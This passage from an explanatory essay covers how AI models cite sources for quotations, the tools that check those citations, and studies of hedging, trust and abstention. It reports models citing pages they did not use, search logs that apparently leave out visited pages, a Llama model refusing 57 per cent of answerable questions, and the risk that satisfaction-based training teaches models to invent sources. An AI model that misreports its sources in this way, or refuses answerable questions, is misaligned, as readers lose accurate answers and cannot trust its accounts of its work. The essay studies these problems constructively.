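Nearly a third of these references had problems, far more than in an ordinary list. Suppose RefChecker examined 10,000 references containing 14 fabrications, the rate İlter found. With the error rates in the table, it would catch nearly all 14 but also flag about 5,060 real references, so fewer than one in 300 flagged references would be fabricated. Some of the others would have lesser errors, and cleaner input than a PDF would probably reduce the false alarms. At these error rates, though, an assistant that deleted every flagged reference would lose about half of its good sources. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking flagged references by hand.

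### Detecting quotation errors

None of these checkers reads the cited paper to see whether it supports the statement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on this harder task in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, where the models had to label each statement as supported by its source, contradicted by it, or impossible to judge from it.

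The researchers used an F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, and averaged it over the three labels. On short statements that each made a single scientific claim, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for the task scored 87 per cent. On 222 real citations from leading journals, its best score was 51 per cent. It scored 24 per cent on contradicted statements, the label that matters most for catching errors. SciBERT, a much smaller and older model, did slightly better on the real citations, scoring 53 per cent on average and 29 per cent on contradicted statements.

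Before training, the Qwen model labelled 87 per cent of a sample of the simple statements as supported, often because the statement and the source shared a topic. Training made this less common, but subtler errors remained. For example, one paper reported that the number of Nigerian doctors in the United States had increased more than that of any other group of African-trained doctors. The model labelled this as support for the claim that Nigerian doctors were the largest group.

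Real citations are harder to check partly because they often contain several claims, and the source may support only some of them. Huang and colleagues also counted partly supported statements as contradicted, and human checkers can disagree about which statements are partly supported. They tested small trained models and general models from 2025, so today's leading models may do better. But a program that misses most quotation errors can't show that an answer has none.

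### Searching the training text

When a model answers without searching, there is no cited page to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the model's training text instead. The tool works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

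The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training text. It keeps those with the rarest word combinations, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and merges overlaps. It then ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the question and answer.

The search is fast because the researchers had sorted the training text in advance by the words that follow each position, much as a dictionary sorts entries by their letters. Each comparison halves the part of the list that could contain a match, so even a list of 4.6 trillion positions takes only about

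log<sub>2</sub>(4.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 42

comparisons. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

A match proves that the words were in the training text, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the matching document caused the answer or supports it. When a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so the first document to contain a famous quotation could easily be missing from the results.

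Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. The tool did well on stretches of 7 tokens, but on longer ones the true source no longer ranked first. Quotations that people have reworded in retelling should cause the same difficulty.

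The method also requires the complete training text. Companies usually keep this text private, so outsiders cannot use the method to trace the answers of most commercial assistants.

### The sources a model states and the sources it uses

An assistant can cite one page while drawing its answer from another, or from memory. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others, who found that up to 57 per cent of citations in systems that retrieve documents were "post-rationalized". In those cases, the model had answered from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match.

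*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the sources a model uses by examining its attention. As the model writes each token, components called attention heads assign weights to different parts of the input, and each head's weights add up to one. OmniTrace averages these weights over the last third of the network's layers, then adds up the weight on each passage, image, or second of audio or video while the model writes a sentence. It labels a source as evidence if that source's total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other sources of its kind.

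Attention alone does not prove that a source influenced the answer, so the researchers replaced the highest-ranked sources with blank text, silence or black frames and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. In all three models tested, hiding these sources lowered the probability more than hiding the same number of random ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect was 77 to 96 per cent as large as that of a much slower method that hides each source in turn.

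The researchers then asked the models to cite their evidence. Qwen2.5-Omni gave at least one valid citation in 82 per cent of its answers about documents, but only 38 per cent about audio and 31 per cent about video. When it did cite sources for answers about documents, hiding the sources OmniTrace found had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the ones the model cited. The ratio was 3.1 for audio, and there was little difference for video. Of the 120 audio answers that gave a time span, 32 just repeated the example in the instructions.

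The model's citations were still better than random choices. For single sentences about documents, they identified the relevant source more specifically than OmniTrace did. Another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, cited document passages and seconds of video that mattered more to its answers than those OmniTrace chose. Yan and colleagues conclude that how far a citation can be trusted depends on the model and the type of source. They tested open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Because the method needs access to attention weights, outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial assistant that returns only text.

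A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. Hiding each source in turn measures influence most directly, but the resulting rankings agreed less well than OmniTrace's with the evidence that people had marked. Developers need to measure influence to check whether an assistant describes its own work honestly, while readers verifying a quotation need a page that contains it, even if the model didn't use that page.

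### A perfect match with the wrong page

The *Oxford Dictionary of Quotations* cited Consuelo Vanderbilt Balsan's memoirs for the joke about poisoned coffee. An assistant that did the same could pass every check described here, even though the joke is much older than the book. The book exists, the program could copy its catalogue record without error, and the memoirs do credit the joke to Astor and Churchill.

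Exact matching confirms that the words are on the page, but none of these programs checks whether they appeared earlier elsewhere. A developer could add a program that searches dated archives for the same words and close variants. If it found an older text, it could stop the assistant from calling the later one the original. Otherwise, the assistant could describe its source only as the earliest found and name the archives searched.

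## How should an assistant show its doubt, and do readers use it?

An assistant that has checked an attribution still has to tell the reader how well supported the attribution is. It can do this in several ways, which give the reader different information.

| Display | What it tells the reader | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be Lincoln" | The attribution is doubtful | The doubt could be about the name, the wording or the date |
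| A percentage | How likely the attribution is to be right | Readers may think it measures something else, and it may be badly calibrated |
| A grade, such as "attributed" | What kind of evidence exists | Readers may not know the scale |
| A record of searches | Where the assistant looked and what it opened | The record may be incomplete, and a long one looks thorough even if it omits the right archive |
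| The claim beside the source passage | Whether the page contains the words | A late copy can look like proof of origin |

People disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the assistant had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

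A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is. But "85 per cent confident" is at least as ambiguous for a quotation, since it could also mean that 85 per cent of websites name Lincoln. "An 85 per cent chance that Lincoln said these words" would be clearer. A grade like those in quotation dictionaries avoids false precision, because it describes evidence that readers can look up.

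A record of searches is useful only if it is complete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that models with search gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 34 per cent of Gemini's answers and 24 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o models. GPT-4o's logs listed almost exactly the pages its answers cited. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed the other pages from the logs, partly because 7 per cent of the cited pages were missing too. If they are right, a reader of such a log might think the model had read two pages when it had read ten.

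Strauss and colleagues want developers to publish a standard record of each step, from the query to the citation. For source-finding, this record would have to include searches that found nothing, which a list of visited pages leaves out.

### One attribution rewritten

Suppose that an assistant answers a question about a famous saying with this sentence:

> Abraham Lincoln said that you can't fool all the people all the time.

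A more honest answer might be:

> I'm not sure that Lincoln said this, though people often credit him with it. The earliest copy I found is in a letter by H. Clay Bascom in *The Voice*, a New York newspaper, from 3 September 1885, twenty years after Lincoln died. Bascom only asked whether the saying was Lincoln's. I read a mailing-list post about the letter, but not the newspaper page. I also searched Lincoln's collected works and one newspaper archive up to August 1885, and didn't find the saying. A record from Lincoln's lifetime of him saying or writing the words would settle the question.

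The history in this example is real, but the reading and searches are imaginary. The first paragraph keeps the popular attribution separate from the evidence for it, so a reader in a hurry can stop there and still avoid repeating the mistake.

The "Read" line matters because the post's author could have miscopied the date. A librarian can use the line after it to decide which archives to try next. The last line describes evidence that could confirm the attribution, but no search could rule Lincoln out.

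A percentage would add little here, because the assistant has no obvious way to calculate the chance that Lincoln made an unrecorded remark. A figure such as "30 per cent" would wrongly suggest that it had one.

### Do citations raise trust?

Readers seem to trust an answer more when it has a citation, even an irrelevant one. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw one or five citations with every answer. Within the second group, some saw the top Google results for the answer, and the rest saw links taken at random from other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

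Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, but five citations earned no more than one. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the main text gives figures only for answers whose random citations participants checked. Those answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could explain. If both results hold, irrelevant citations raise trust only when readers don't check them.

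The statistics probably make the findings look more certain than they are. The main test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Ding and colleagues measured only trust, while *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined reliance. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the 2025 paper, sources made people more confident in their own answers. Checking those sources helped people judge when to rely on the AI, though even then they sometimes relied on wrong answers.

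### How often do readers open the links?

Participants in Ding's experiment checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 per cent. Moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as checking, so participants may have read the cited pages even less often. About 42 per cent of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and an AI system's answers with links, and recorded their clicks. In the raw data, participants opened a link for 31 to 35 per cent of the answers, depending on the group. The statistical model put the rate at 3 to 7 per cent. Both figures can be right if a few people click very often and most hardly ever do, because the raw rate averages over everyone, while the model estimates the rate for a typical person.

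The same participants said they had based 64 to 72 per cent of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they opened sources only about half that often. One said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer". A title can easily match a false attribution, since many web pages put Lincoln's name above the saying.

Surveys may therefore overstate how much people check. In Warren's survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the rest said they sometimes did. The experiments are no better a guide to everyday habits, because the participants were paid and given a task. None of these studies asked people to trace a quotation, which usually takes longer than checking a medical fact.

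### Does a hedge stop people from accepting errors?

Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges reduce overreliance, meaning that people accept an AI's wrong answers. They had 404 people, in four groups, answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from an AI that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The third group saw no hedges, and the fourth had no AI.

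The paper reports how often people agreed with the system (*A*) and how often they were correct (*C*). Because the system was right half the time and the questions had only two possible answers, these figures also show roughly how often people gave the system's answer when it was right and when it was wrong:

when right: *A* + *C* − 0.5

when wrong: *A* − *C* + 0.5.

| Group | Agreed | Correct | Same answer when AI was right | Same answer when AI was wrong |
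|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

The last two columns are approximate because the published percentages are model estimates. They suggest that first-person hedges made people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. But people who saw these hedges still gave the system's wrong answer far more often than people who had never seen it. The results for impersonal hedges were weaker and not statistically significant, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy, so the study doesn't prove that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" work better.

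The hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so they must have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people searched the web for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, which suggests that seeing some hedges made them more careful with every answer. The extra care was worthwhile because the system was wrong half the time. If an assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, random hedges would mostly waste readers' time.

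Newer experiments are less encouraging. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most came with a confidence indicator, sources or both. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

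The indicators stopped making a difference once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is of limited reassurance, because someone who asks about a quotation rarely finds that out.

More detailed displays of doubt can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no display of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the less certain words shaded red.

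The red shading made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as safe, though the study's design can't confirm this. The diagram made people less likely to check the links or search the web. No display reliably improved accuracy. The researchers also calculated and drew the uncertainty differently across the displays, so the level of detail may not have caused the results.

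Shading words has another problem for quotations, because the shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word. A wrong name can be very probable if it appears beside a saying on thousands of web pages.

### Training a model to abstain

A display can show only doubt that the model expresses or software detects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty. Developers have since trained some models to abstain, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one method in detail.

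The researchers collected passages from public sources and had a language model write factual questions about them. They checked each answer against its passage, then had a model review the questions again. If an answer, such as the calories in a product, depended on a particular record or might go out of date, the model replaced it with "[IDK]", for "I don't know". It kept the answers to questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts.

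The researchers then generated four responses to each question, using a prompt that permitted abstaining, and kept only correct answers and abstentions as training examples. Training on these examples can still reinforce guessing, because if a model guesses four times and is right once, only the lucky guess remains.

For the largest model, the team also used reinforcement learning, which makes well-scored responses more likely. The training included 7,500 factual questions, half of which had "[IDK]" as the target. The rewards were:

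| Target | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known answer | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "[IDK]" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a question with a known answer, guessing pays whenever the chance of being right is above 25 per cent. That is a low bar for naming a source. But the model doesn't know which kind of question it has. Let *q* be the chance that the target is "[IDK]", and *p* the chance of being right if it isn't. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average, and abstaining earns *q* + 0.25(1 − *q*), so answering is better only when

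*p* > 0.25 + *q*/(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 20 per cent, the model needs to be more than 50 per cent sure for answering to be better than abstaining. If *q* is above about 43 per cent, abstaining is always better. The training therefore rewards a model for learning which kinds of question to decline, which is different from recognising what it doesn't know. It also doesn't teach the model to search for a source and report that it found none.

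Training the model to abstain had mixed results. On AA-Omniscience, the factual test by Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 84.9 per cent before reinforcement learning to 79.2 per cent in the version trained to abstain. The team then merged this version with four others trained for different skills, such as search and tool use, and the rate fell to 65.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came from merging, for reasons the report doesn't explain. The share of right answers stayed at about 24 per cent throughout, so the model hallucinated less without giving fewer correct answers.

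The latest models from the large developers have rates of 4 to 59 per cent on a newer version of the test. Much lower rates are therefore possible, but the figures don't show how the companies achieved them.

Calibrated wording is harder to train because someone first has to decide how much confidence a phrase expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a model write fifty versions of the same answer, from highly confident to completely uncertain, and people annotated them. If readers take "I believe it was Twain" to mean about 70 per cent, researchers can score the phrase like any other stated confidence, and a developer could use that score as a reward in training.

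### What doubt costs

A developer may lose users' goodwill when its assistant honestly declines to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with responses from an AI system. The system declined to answer zero, two or four of the questions, and its right and wrong answers were about equally common. People rated their satisfaction with each response on a five-point scale.

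Participants liked right answers best, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Judging from the reported averages, a wrong answer scored roughly 1.6 points higher than a refusal. Refusing didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate.

When there were two refusals, adding a brief reason, such as "as I found conflicting information", raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

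The participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer. A journalist about to print a quotation might rate the answers differently. The refusals were also unhelpful, whereas an assistant that abstains well says where it looked and what the reader could try next. But if a developer trains a model on ratings like these, the model will learn to invent a source rather than admit it found none.

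Some refusals are unhelpful. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered but refused 57 per cent of the questions it should have answered. Copilot behaved similarly in the Tow Center's test.

In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Readers can learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* reported that five of six popular chatbots printed a small warning about mistakes below their answers. The same warning appears under right and wrong answers, so it can't help readers choose which answers to check.

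Long evidence notes contain useful information, but few people will read them. One of Warren's interviewees said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush.

### Marking only the weak attributions

One reply to these objections is to mark only the attributions that lack direct evidence. Suppose an assistant makes 100 attributions and 20 are wrong. If it hedges all of them, the hedges don't help a reader tell which are wrong. If it marks 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, three-quarters of the marked attributions are wrong, compared with one in sixteen of the rest. A reader can then find 15 of the 20 errors by checking 20 attributions instead of 100.

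An assistant could show the source passage when it has direct evidence and hedge when it doesn't. This requires a definition of direct evidence that software or a person can apply. For a quotation, it could mean that the assistant opened a text by the speaker, or a dated report by someone who heard the words, and found the words there. A page on a quotation website would not count as direct evidence.

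Readers may take every unmarked attribution as verified, but in the example, five of the 80 are still wrong. Showing the source passage helps, because readers can at least see what the attribution is based on.

The assistant should also put its doubt in the same sentence as the name. Someone copying a quotation into a speech will leave out a warning icon or a note further down, but is more likely to keep the words "attributed to Lincoln". The rest of the evidence can go in a section that readers can open. Warren's interviewees preferred this to a pop-up window and wanted excerpts from the source as well as links, though they were commenting on designs they had not used in practice.

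Users can also tell a model that it may say it has found nothing. In Naboulsi's experiment, this greatly reduced fabricated citations.

Developers can reduce the penalty for abstaining by telling raters whether an answer is right before they score it. When Warren's participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale. It fell further when the wrong answer had a high-confidence label.
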